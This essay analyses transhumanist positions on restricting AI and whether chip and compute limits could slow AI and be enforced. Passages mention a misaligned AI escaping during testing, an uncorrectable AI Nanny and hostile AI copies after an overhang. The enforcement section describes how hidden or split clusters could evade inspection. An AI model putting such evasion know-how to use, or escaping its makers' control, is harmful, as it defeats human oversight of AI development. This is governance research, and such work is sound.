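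The old Extropians now disagree about AI. In January 2026, More, Sandberg and the artist Natasha Vita-More debated Yudkowsky, who had once been on their mailing list and shared their enthusiasm for AI. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), More stressed that AGI might save people from ageing, while Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that did not comply. Yudkowsky would call the treaty a success if humanity survived, even if enforcing it started a conventional war.

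His opponents preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards. Three safeguards that each miss one danger in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if they fail independently, but still one in ten if they all have the same weakness. An AI clever enough to look for shared weaknesses would make the one-in-a-thousand figure hard to rely on.

### Freedom and other people's risk

Freedom over one's own body does not include a right to endanger everyone else. Vita-More's definition of morphological freedom, in Humanity+'s *The Transhumanist Manifesto*, covers a person's right to enhance themselves and never to be coerced into it. A person who gets a brain implant mainly risks their own life, while a person who builds a dangerous AI risks everyone's. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to about 82 million expected deaths, which is more than the number of people who now die worldwide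 in a year.

This doesn't mean that developers need everyone's consent. Drivers and airlines endanger strangers too, and requiring unanimous agreement would stop nearly all human activity, as well as any worldwide limit. Societies usually decide by law how much risk people may impose on each other. Freedom to innovate is a good reason to tolerate small risks, but a much weaker reason to tolerate a serious risk of extinction. How serious the risk from AI is remains a factual question that can't be settled by appealing to freedom.

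The argument from freedom is much stronger against broad limits than against narrow ones. People who buy a faster computer to edit films endanger nobody, yet a moratorium like Berglas's would restrict them along with the AI companies. Governments restrict plutonium even for buyers who mean no harm, but hardly anyone needs plutonium, while almost everyone uses chips. A cap on the largest training runs would not restrict ordinary users, at least at first.

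## Transhumanists who accept public control

James Hughes was executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, according to Hachette Book Group's author page, *James Hughes*, and Ben Goertzel has spent his career trying to build AGI. Yet both have proposed worldwide controls on technology. Many transhumanists think AI could be very dangerous, but they disagree about whether anyone can safely hold the power to stop it. More, in his reply to Joy for the Extropy Institute, called relinquishment "ethically appalling". Others would accept inspectors, bans or even supervision by a machine if a transformed future came later.

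### Hughes's global regulators

Hughes opposes both relinquishment and leaving technology to the market. He doubts that governments would ever completely ban a technology with valuable peaceful uses. After the Second World War, many scientists wanted every country to renounce nuclear weapons. Instead, the United Nations created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 to make nuclear power safe. From the 1970s, the agency increasingly investigated countries suspected of using power stations as cover for weapons programmes. Hughes calls this progress slight but says it is the only progress anyone has made.

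Hughes also thinks a ban would weaken the countries that obeyed it. Laboratories barred from handling smallpox cannot develop better vaccines against it, and a ban on robotics would stop research into defences against other people's robots. New technology might also protect people from natural dangers such as pandemics, asteroids and ageing. He suggests that, over several decades, giving up technology might be riskier than continuing to develop it.

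He thinks the market does no better, because nobody makes money by preventing a hypothetical apocalypse. He wants public money for protective research and a special tax on companies that profit from dangerous technologies.

His regulators could inspect laboratories, and violations would trigger penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He cites the biologist George Church's proposal for controlling machines that make DNA. Manufacturers would fit each machine with an electronic locator, program it to refuse dangerous sequences, sell it only to approved laboratories and register it with an international authority. MIRI's plan for tracking AI chips is similar.

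For AI, Hughes proposed much more intrusive monitoring, covering the entire global information infrastructure, because he thought AI researchers needed no recognisable facility. The people who fight computer viruses would work with police and cyberwarfare agencies to look for "self-willed information architectures". Inspectors today can visit large data centres, so a regulator could begin with much less surveillance than Hughes expected.

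Hughes's own historical examples suggest that his plan would be hard to carry out. The United States and Russia refused "anytime, anywhere" inspections in their nuclear treaties of the early 1990s. In 2001 the United States rejected spot checks on biological laboratories, partly to protect commercial secrets. (Hughes writes that it withdrew from the Biological Weapons Convention, but it withdrew only from the talks on inspections.) If bans are politically impossible, an agency that can send troops into a sovereign country seems at least as unlikely. Hughes admits that his proposal may sound just as quixotic as a ban, but answers that few people expected the Soviet Union to collapse either.

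Developing countries also held up the talks on biological weapons, because they wanted the treaty to help them acquire biotechnology for peaceful purposes. They had good reason to, since drug companies neglect many of the infectious diseases that kill people in poor countries, where patients can't pay. These countries have the most to gain from new technology, so they would lose the most under a treaty that simply denied it to them, and they would probably refuse to sign. Hughes wants regulation to spread technology fairly as well as safely. A treaty on AI might likewise have to guarantee poorer countries a share of the permitted computing power.

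Hughes expects democracies to be better at this than dictatorships, because unions, campaigners and journalists can report a suspicious outbreak or a secret laboratory. He does not ask for a limit on computing as a whole, and the surveillance systems he proposes would need a great deal of computing power.

### Wood's two burdens of proof

David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, wants to control AI partly because he fears its owners. In notes for a talk, posted on his blog dw2, he predicts that once AGI can do almost every job better than people, most people will have no economic value and will depend on a few oligarchs they cannot control. He concludes that society must harness AI before it approaches that level. In the same notes, he looks forward to a life better than the paradises of philosophers and religions.

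In a later post, *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance* (2026), Wood argues that the usual practice of testing a product and correcting its faults after release is inadequate where a failure could do irreversible harm to civilisation. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with people's, might escape during testing. He would therefore require developers to provide clear evidence of safety at the design stage. Nobody can currently do this for superintelligence, so in practice the rule would stop its development.

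But Wood also puts an exceptionally high burden of proof on any arrangement that concentrates power almost irreversibly, which could include a world AI authority. If neither the developer nor the regulator can meet the required standard, his principles don't determine which should give way. They do favour a regulator whose decisions people can challenge and reverse, and local decision-making except where the danger is global.

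Wood differs most from critics of transhumanism in his commitment to continued life. He thinks society should do what it reasonably can to protect anyone who wants to go on living from involuntary death, and should let them benefit from medicine that reduces the burden of ageing. In his 2016 book *The Abolition of Aging* he argued for much greater investment in rejuvenation research. Governments can fund that research without waiting for a superintelligence to do it.

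If the research succeeds, this is a good answer to the objection that people would die during a delay. In one case in Bostrom's timing model, a 50 percent risk falls by a tenth each year. The best delay in that case is about 20 years at the real death rate, but about 27 if medicine first halves that rate, because fewer people would die while waiting. Wood's commitments apply to dangerous technologies and do not include a cap on all computing. Another post on dw2 compares strategies by how many organisations may legally develop superintelligence, a rule that applies to developers rather than to everyone who owns a computer.

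### Smarter people before smarter machines

Yudkowsky, who led the founding of the organisation now called MIRI, once wanted computing to advance faster. In his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", which Goertzel quotes in a 2015 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he calculated that computers would match the human brain in 2021 and added that "personally, I'd like to do it sooner". (The Singularity is a point beyond which technology changes too fast for people to predict.) He assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once AIs did the research, the first doubling would take two years. They would then think twice as fast, so the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. However many doublings there were, they would take no more than four years in total.

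Goertzel thought that Yudkowsky was at the time more excited than frightened, and hoped to work out how to make a friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one. Yudkowsky gradually came to think this was much harder than he had expected. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, now want a worldwide ban on superintelligence. They still hope that humanity will eventually have the kind of future Yudkowsky was eager to reach, so unlike someone who wanted people to remain as they are, they would not want the ban to last for ever.

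In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest using the time that a ban would provide to make people more intelligent, probably through biotechnology, so that they could try to solve the problem of safe superintelligence. An advantage is that enhanced people would start with human feelings and attachments, which nobody knows how to give an AI reliably. But greater intelligence does not make people kind or cautious, and some might use it to evade the ban.

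The plan could also be slow. If parents enhanced their children by selecting embryos, the children would need perhaps 25 years to grow up and learn the field. At the present death rate, about 19 percent of the people now alive would die in that time. Someone who counts only existing people could accept the delay if the ban prevented a catastrophe that was otherwise nearly certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe it is. The delay would make no sense to that person if the risk were only 10 percent. A treatment that worked on adults would shorten the wait, but raising adult intelligence substantially may be much harder.

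These transhumanists want to stop superintelligence, so they do not object to computers in general. They hope to enhance people biologically, which would not require uploading, so a limit on large clusters would hinder them less than it would transhumanists who want to live in a computer. MIRI's draft treaty, however, goes beyond limiting clusters and would also restrict some research into chips.

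### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, doubted that people could control technology at all. He thought governments were too slow to enforce even the narrow bans that Kurzweil favoured, and that China and Russia would see an opportunity if the United States stopped work on AI. He also thought it was becoming possible to do more damage with less money and skill. He therefore considered building an AI that would hold back dangerous technology while people worked out how to have a good Singularity.

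The AI Nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance and would control a huge number of robots. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence or doing anything that most people would oppose. It would help abolish disease and involuntary death, prevent rival technologies from interfering with its work, and hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel chose arbitrarily. If nobody had solved the problem by then, people could start the Nanny again.

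He conceded that installing it would require either unprecedented cooperation between the most powerful governments or someone seizing power. He called the idea odious, as he did government, but thought it might be necessary.

One critic told Goertzel that the Nanny would be harder to build than an AI that improved itself drastically while remaining friendly. Goertzel found this wholly implausible. The Nanny would not redesign its own mind, so its makers would avoid the problem of keeping its goals stable as it became far more intelligent than they were.

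He is right that this removes one difficulty, but the remaining ones may be nearly as bad. The Nanny's makers would still have to specify its goals correctly and make sure it had adopted them. Goertzel wanted it to stay open to the suggestion that it had misunderstood its goals, but admitted it might misunderstand this instruction too. When asked what would happen if somebody found a fatal flaw after it was switched on, he replied "Oops". Its makers might not be able to correct the flaw, because a machine strong enough to stop every rival could also stop them.

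The Nanny would also be powerful. Goertzel described it as mildly superhuman, but suggested that it might be as far above people as people are above apes, which most would call superintelligence. He expected to build it from software with explicitly written goals, and accepted that the task might be much harder if designers understood little of how the AI worked internally. This is largely true of today's leading systems, whose abilities come mostly from training. If researchers ever learned to build a trustworthy Nanny, they would already have solved much of the problem it was supposed to give them time to solve.

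If the Nanny did work, it would answer the transhumanist objection about lost lives better than any treaty could. Nobody would die of old age while waiting, so Goertzel could dismiss even an unnecessary 180-year delay by saying that patience is a virtue. The Nanny would also make computers plentiful, since Goertzel lists them among the goods that it should make no longer scarce. His proposal is therefore almost the opposite of a limit on computing. The Nanny would have to watch people closely to stop them from doing certain things with their machines.

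By 2015 Goertzel thought that Bostrom and Yudkowsky exaggerated the danger from AI by presenting merely possible disasters as likely. He also disliked the suggestion that a small elite might develop advanced AI in secret. He had wanted an open, international and democratic project to build the Nanny. His case for the Nanny also rested on his worries about engineered viruses and nanotechnology.

### Changing the order of inventions

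Differential technological development means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect people from them. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, credits the idea to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), though Bostrom had already proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002). Sandberg starts from Bostrom's conjecture that, unless research effectively stops, people will sooner or later acquire every important capability technology can provide. If so, a ban can only postpone a dangerous invention, but the order of inventions could still make an enormous difference. Sandberg suggests that if Europeans had developed vaccines before they began long sea voyages, the Americas might have escaped their great epidemics.

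Fully developed quantum computers could break nearly all current encryption, so researchers are already working on encryption that would withstand them. This would protect people's secrets without banning quantum computers. In other cases, engineers can make a dangerous technology safer, as they did by adding electronic locks to nuclear weapons, or replace it with something less harmful, such as clean energy instead of coal.

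Governments can sometimes speed up a protective technology considerably. The price of solar panels falls by about 20 percent each time total shipments double, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 percent. Progress in AI safety is much harder to buy this way, because nobody knows how to measure it as easily as a panel's price.

Speeding up safety research and slowing down AI also work well together. Suppose safety research needs another 20 years at its present pace, but AGI is only ten years away. To finish in time, researchers would have to double their pace, or governments would have to halve the pace of AI. If researchers worked one and a half times as fast and AI progressed three-quarters as fast, the safety research and AGI would each take a little over 13 years. The example assumes that safety researchers can make the same progress without more capable AI to study, which Bostrom doubts.

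Sandberg would rather put more effort into protective work. Researchers resist cuts in their funding but welcome new grants, and a protective project needs only one willing funder, whereas a ban can fail if a single developer ignores it. He also reviews earlier bans and finds that none was fully effective. Bans tend to work when the equipment needed is large and visible, when few people want the technology, and when one authority makes the decisions. A treaty on blinding laser weapons took effect in 1998, before armies had used them, and interest in them seems to have remained low. American limits on exporting encryption largely failed in the 1990s because programmers could easily copy the code.

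By this standard, advanced chips are a mixed case. The factories are easy to find, but almost everyone wants the chips and several governments would have to agree.

Sandberg does not reject slowing AI, but he thinks giving up AI is not the most plausible answer because people want its benefits too much. He would rather develop ways to make AI safe before it becomes very powerful. He also reports the argument that safe superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology because superintelligence could protect people from other dangers. He leaves open whether this is correct.

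His account gives little support to a limit on all computing. He warns that differential development works poorly for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. Faster chips help people build dangerous AI, but also design vaccines and test safety methods. A rule about the largest AI training runs fits his account better.

### The charge of abandoning transhumanism

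*The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, a critical study of the movement, quotes More's definition of transhumanism, which includes the study of technology's potential dangers, but argues that More understates transhumanists' faith in good results. It says that judging the dangers greater than the benefits "would seem to contravene the transhumanist ideology". By this reasoning, Yudkowsky stopped being a transhumanist when he decided that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

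Transhumanists can believe in using technology to overcome human limits and still think that one technology is too dangerous for now. Yudkowsky and Soares want to enhance people before building superintelligence, which is itself a transhumanist plan. Goertzel hoped that after the AI Nanny's 200 years, some copies of himself would merge with vastly more powerful minds while others stayed much as he was, and he wanted everyone else to have the same choice.

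The charge would be much stronger against someone who wanted to stop these changes permanently. Goertzel rejects a permanent limit in his 2011 essay, but in his academic paper on the idea, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity "eternally". That version, like a permanent freeze on all computing, would give up much of what he hoped for. A temporary limit on AI preserves those hopes for humanity, though not for the transhumanists who die before it ends.

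## Would limits on chips slow AI?

A temporary limit on computing can provide more time only if slower progress in chips also slows AI. Companies also improve AI by spending more money and finding better methods, and a limit on chips might not restrict either.

### How fast each driver grows

Training compute grows because companies spend more and because each dollar buys more computation. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute, although the figures cover different periods.

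Most of the growth in AI compute has come from higher spending. Performance per dollar hardly changed between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Yet during 2023, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. AI compute can evidently grow very fast for a while without getting much cheaper.

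Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. Researchers usually track how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same level of ability. MIRI's draft treaty relies on an estimate of threefold progress a year, meaning that the compute needed falls by two-thirds. Anson Ho, lead author on the study that produced the estimate, gives it an error range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold in his Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is now tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

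Other estimates are both lower and higher than his. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the improvement at about 1.6-fold a year when model size and the amount of training data stay the same. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price customers pay for a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Some of that fall comes from competition and cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that removing these leaves about threefold a year for algorithms.

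The estimates vary so much partly because the data are thin. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Treating that difference as one month's progress would imply an absurd gain of more than 200-million-fold in a year.

The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's figure describes how quickly latecomers can match an AI that already exists. Latecomers can use distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. In an early example that Ho cites, a distilled model kept 97 percent of the original's abilities and needed 3 percent of the compute. But somebody has to train the larger model first, so rates of catching up probably overstate how fast the best AI would improve if nobody could get more compute.

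### A worked example

If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, developers gain as much each year as they would from 15 times the compute with unchanged algorithms. Researchers call the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute."

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to divide the growth between its causes. They also suit AI because its abilities seem to rise by roughly equal steps each time effective compute multiplies by a given factor. Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared.

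In powers of ten, fivefold growth is 0.70 and threefold growth is 0.48, for a total of 1.18. Better chips contribute 0.17 of that total, since 0.17 is the logarithm of 1.49. If chips stopped improving but spending kept rising at the same rate, growth on this scale would fall by about 15 percent, compared with about 59 percent if total training compute were frozen.

The table repeats the calculation for other rates of algorithmic progress. The last two columns show how long a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take.

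| Yearly algorithmic gain | Growth lost if chips stop improving | Growth lost if compute is frozen | Years to a thousandfold gain, no limit | Years with frozen compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 19% | 77% | 3.3 | 14.7 |
| 3-fold | 15% | 59% | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 10% | 41% | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | 7% | 28% | 1.2 | 1.7 |

A rule that stopped only the next generation of chips, which Branwen thought states could best enforce, looks weak in every row of the table. With threefold algorithmic progress, it would delay a thousandfold gain by about five months, while freezing total compute would delay that gain by nearly four years.

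A ban on better chips would have little effect at first because spending on training runs is growing so fast, but that growth can't last. At the present rate, a $1 billion training run today would be followed by a $1 trillion one in less than six years. Once spending grew by only 10 percent a year, better chips would account for about four-fifths of the growth in compute, and a ban would have a much larger effect.

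A freeze on chip production would not immediately stop training compute from growing, because companies could use a larger share of their existing chips for a single training run. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If it ran at a third of its full speed for 100 days, it could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. That is roughly nine times what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, one of the larger training runs whose size outsiders have estimated. To stop that growth, governments would also have to limit how companies use the chips they already own.

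The same chips can also do more work over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips may explain some of the difference, and a freeze would stop that part of the growth.

### Do better algorithms need more compute?

The table assumes that chips and algorithms improve independently. If researchers need more compute to improve algorithms, a freeze would slow both.

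*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that many algorithmic advances had needed very little compute. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, catalogued 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had published unusually full accounts of their training, and estimated how much compute the original experiments had used. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A quarter needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

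But his count gives a minor refinement the same weight as a major discovery, so half the innovations could account for much more or much less than half the progress. It also leaves out unpublished failed experiments, whatever companies such as OpenAI and Google kept secret, and often the expensive later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. The experiments are also getting bigger. Among those that needed a significant number of operations, that number grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s.

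The strongest evidence on the other side comes from an MIT paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). It compares the Transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as developers use more compute, whereas most of the smaller improvements the researchers tested gave about the same benefit at every scale.

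Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to the training runs of 2023 and could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold over an LSTM. The switch to the Transformer contributed 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed 3.7-fold. Together these make up 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Everything else they included contributed only 2.6-fold. They infer that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress.

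Taken literally, this would mean that a freeze in the worked example removed 88 percent of the threefold yearly gain in algorithms. Overall growth would then fall by 95 percent, and a thousandfold gain would take more than 50 years. But the largest Transformer they tested had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and today's leading models have vastly more. As Ho points out, they extrapolated to training runs about 100,000 times as large as their experiments. They also did not study reasoning models or test better training data, which Ho thinks may explain much of the recent progress. A freeze would also leave developers with the enormous amount of compute they already have and the gains that came with it.

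Barnett's findings and those from MIT conflict less than they seem to. The inventors of the Transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight chips, but most of the benefit came years later, when companies used the design with far more compute. Under a freeze, researchers might still invent something equally good, but they would get only the benefit available at the current scale.

Researchers with limited compute might also fail to recognise a useful improvement. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained small models with several known improvements. Some of these helped at every scale they tested and together cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Others, which help mainly in large models, made the smallest ones worse, and a researcher who could only run small experiments would probably have rejected them. Researchers can also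 make the opposite mistake, because some ideas work well in small models but less well in large ones. This may be why AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments.

A middle assumption seems more reasonable than either extreme. Suppose a freeze halved algorithmic progress on the logarithmic scale, from threefold to about 1.7-fold a year. Total growth would fall by about 80 percent on that scale, and a thousandfold gain would take 12 to 13 years instead of two and a half.

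AI might eventually do AI research itself, and a chip limit would then slow progress much less than before. A company whose AI could replace its researchers might improve its algorithms rapidly without buying any chips, and each improvement would let it run more or better artificial researchers. Ho thinks a shortage of compute makes such rapid improvement less likely but doesn't rule it out. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within one year of automated research at about 15 percent.

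### The overhang

Even if a limit on chips delayed AI, the delay might make AI more dangerous when it arrived. In response to Grace's essay on slowing AI, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that slowing AI would make it easier for a future misaligned AI to take over, because hardware and algorithms would keep improving during the delay.

Suppose governments forbid larger training runs for five years but let companies keep buying chips. If the world's computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, it will be about 120 times as great when the ban ends. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they will be 243 times as efficient. The first company to resume could use a combined gain of nearly 30,000-fold. Without the ban, the same gain would have arrived in stages, and people could have learned from the problems at each one.

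The extra chips would also let a company run more copies of its AI. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. If one copy needed eight chips, a company with 100,000 could run 12,500 copies as soon as it finished training. With 120 times as many chips, it could run 1.5 million, and a hostile AI would be much harder to stop.

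As Barten said, an overhang matters only if the limit ends before AI is safe. The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a short ban on training that lets chipmakers keep adding to the stock of chips. Even then, the stock might be smaller than in the example. Companies buy chips in the hope that better AI will pay for them, so some would buy fewer if they expected the ban to last.

A limit on chip production removes most of the hardware's contribution to the jump. After five years with a fixed stock of chips, the jump would be 243-fold instead of nearly 30,000-fold. If the shortage of compute also slowed algorithmic progress to 1.7-fold a year, the jump would be about 16-fold. Replacing the missing hardware after the limit ended would also take time, because a very large data centre takes about two years to build and manufacturers would have to make the chips to fill it.

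Better algorithms remain a problem for limits on chips because they can spread in a day. Barnett now thinks governments would have to restrict some AI research, as MIRI's draft treaty would, to hold AI back for more than a few months.

A production limit could also create a smaller overhang before it took effect. Barnett warns that states that expect a ban may stockpile chips. Longer negotiations would lead to larger stockpiles, so if a treaty took years to agree, the world might have far more computing power when it began than the negotiators had planned for.

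### American export controls on China

The closest thing to a real trial of chip limits began in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports to China. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, says the rules covered chipmaking equipment and the most powerful chips for training language models. China could still spend as much as it liked on AI research and on chips below the limit.

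Some restricted computing power still reached Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) names smuggling and renting compute through the cloud as ways around the controls. The total is hard to establish because smuggled chips leave few formal records. Chinese developers also achieved a lot with weaker hardware. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a less capable version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Sanderson and colleagues report that Meta used about 31 million hours on H100s for a version of Llama 3 that performed no better, but they add that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

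Even so, Chinese companies are short of compute. In 2025 the American company Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Chinese models are not very far behind American ones. They have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI's analysis *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*. Epoch AI has also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Nearly all the leading open-weight models now come from China, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, so the four-month gap is a rough guide to China's position, although some Chinese developers keep their best models closed.

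The four-month figure may understate the lag. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, or about seven months of progress at the usual 14 points a year. Such a lag is normally the time since the leader reached the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which nobody can measure in advance.

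The lag also depends on the task. In May 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling its models. Distilled models often do better on benchmarks than in general use, so Moonshot's result does not refute Amodei's estimate.

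A lag of several months roughly matches the worked example. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a developer with equally good algorithms but a tenth of the compute should be about ten months behind. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the lag should be about seven months. Distillation and copying would shorten it further. The small gap therefore doesn't prove that compute is unimportant, because at this pace even a tenfold shortage puts a follower less than a year behind.

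It is harder to tell how much of the shortage the controls caused. China did not lead in language models before October 2022 either. When ChatGPT appeared the following month, Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs were not happening in China. American companies also had more money and attracted many of the best researchers, including Chinese ones. If these advantages explain most of China's lag, the controls had less effect than the lag suggests.

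In other ways, the Chinese experience probably understates what a worldwide limit could do. Chinese developers could learn from American breakthroughs which methods were worth trying, and could train on the answers of American models. If everyone faced the same limit, there would be nobody ahead to copy. Nor could developers legally rent better chips in foreign data centres. On the other hand, scarcity gives researchers a reason to look for methods that need less compute, and under a worldwide limit the best-funded American laboratories would be looking too.

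Export controls also allow the most advanced AI to keep improving. A country that always has a tenth of its rival's compute stays about the same number of months behind, however long the controls last. Under a worldwide freeze, the delay would keep growing. If algorithms improved threefold a year and the freeze had no other effects, the world would be about seven months behind its previous course after one year and about six years behind after ten.

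## Can a worldwide limit be enforced without mass surveillance?

The delay from a worldwide freeze would grow each year only if nobody could cheat for long. Critics fear that preventing cheating would require a police state, and even Joy and Hughes, who wanted control, expected inspectors to monitor computer networks. Counting chips is much less intrusive, but the number of people inspectors would have to watch depends mainly on the size of the smallest chip cluster they need to find.

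One H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a secret cluster of 116 could reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. A cluster of about that size fits in a shipping container. Reaching Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ operations in the same time would take about 116,000 chips, enough to fill a very large data centre. An enforcement method that works well for Aguirre's cap may therefore be useless for MIRI's.

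### Tracking new chips

MIRI's draft would have inspectors follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider this technically feasible today because the industry is concentrated. They think nobody can currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, though this could change if older and simpler chips became good enough. Barten also wrote the forum post about postponing AGI.

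Tracking mainly burdens chipmakers, shippers and data centre owners. A regulator might exempt small purchases, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests. But under a low cap, a generous exemption would be risky, because if anyone could buy 16 chips without a record, eight front companies could gather 128.

Tracking also misses chips that manufacturers have already sold. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A thousand of those, if they were as powerful as H100s, could perform 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. Even chips with a known owner can be hard to locate. Epoch AI had matched only 15 percent of all the chips to specific buildings, though it was looking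 for just the largest sites.

### Inspecting declared data centres

Once owners have declared their chips, inspectors can count them and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in.

Cameras don't show what the chips are doing. To check that, inspectors could ask for a record of the work, re-run randomly chosen pieces and see whether the results match. If a tenth of a company's declared work is false and inspectors re-run 50 pieces, the chance that none of the 50 is false is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, so they will almost certainly catch the company unless it can fake the results.

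But if only a thousandth of the work is false, the same check has about a 5 percent chance of finding it. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a thousandth is 100 chips, which could reach MIRI's cap in under four months. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, partly so that inspectors can leave smaller computers alone. Their methods therefore work much better for a high cap than for a low one.

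Companies and governments will also worry that inspectors might steal their models. To prevent this, inspectors could re-run the work on a computer that both sides trust and that reports only whether the company passed. Such a computer would be hard to build because each side would have to rule out hidden flaws in the other's chips. Devices that record power use or intercept traffic between chips could provide further checks, but inspectors might need millions of them, and the most thorough interception would require manufacturers to redesign equipment around the chips.

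A cruder method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions need to send very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside. Inspectors would not need to see code or read conversations. Slow connections could prevent very large training runs, but 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in three months without using chips outside their group. Enforcing MIRI's cap would require smaller groups or additional checks.

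If all these checks failed, inspectors could cut the power to a declared site. This would enforce the limit reliably, but it would also stop the permitted work the treaty was supposed to protect.

### Looking for hidden chips

Hidden data centres are harder to police because inspectors have to find them first. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an experiment in which a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 looks from outside like any other air-conditioned container.

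Electricity records have the same weakness. Only about 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world draw more than 10 megawatts, so inspectors could visit them all, although smelters and cryptocurrency mines have similarly steady demand and could be mistaken for them. A cluster of 100 H100s draws about 0.1 megawatts, as do millions of ordinary commercial customers. Searching all their records would come close to mass surveillance of businesses and would probably not find the cluster.

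A government could also divide a large project among many sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, sharing one training run. Each site would need about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. If the split raised costs by 30 percent, a determined government could easily afford it. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that inspectors can't rule out even a single hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner works hard to conceal it.

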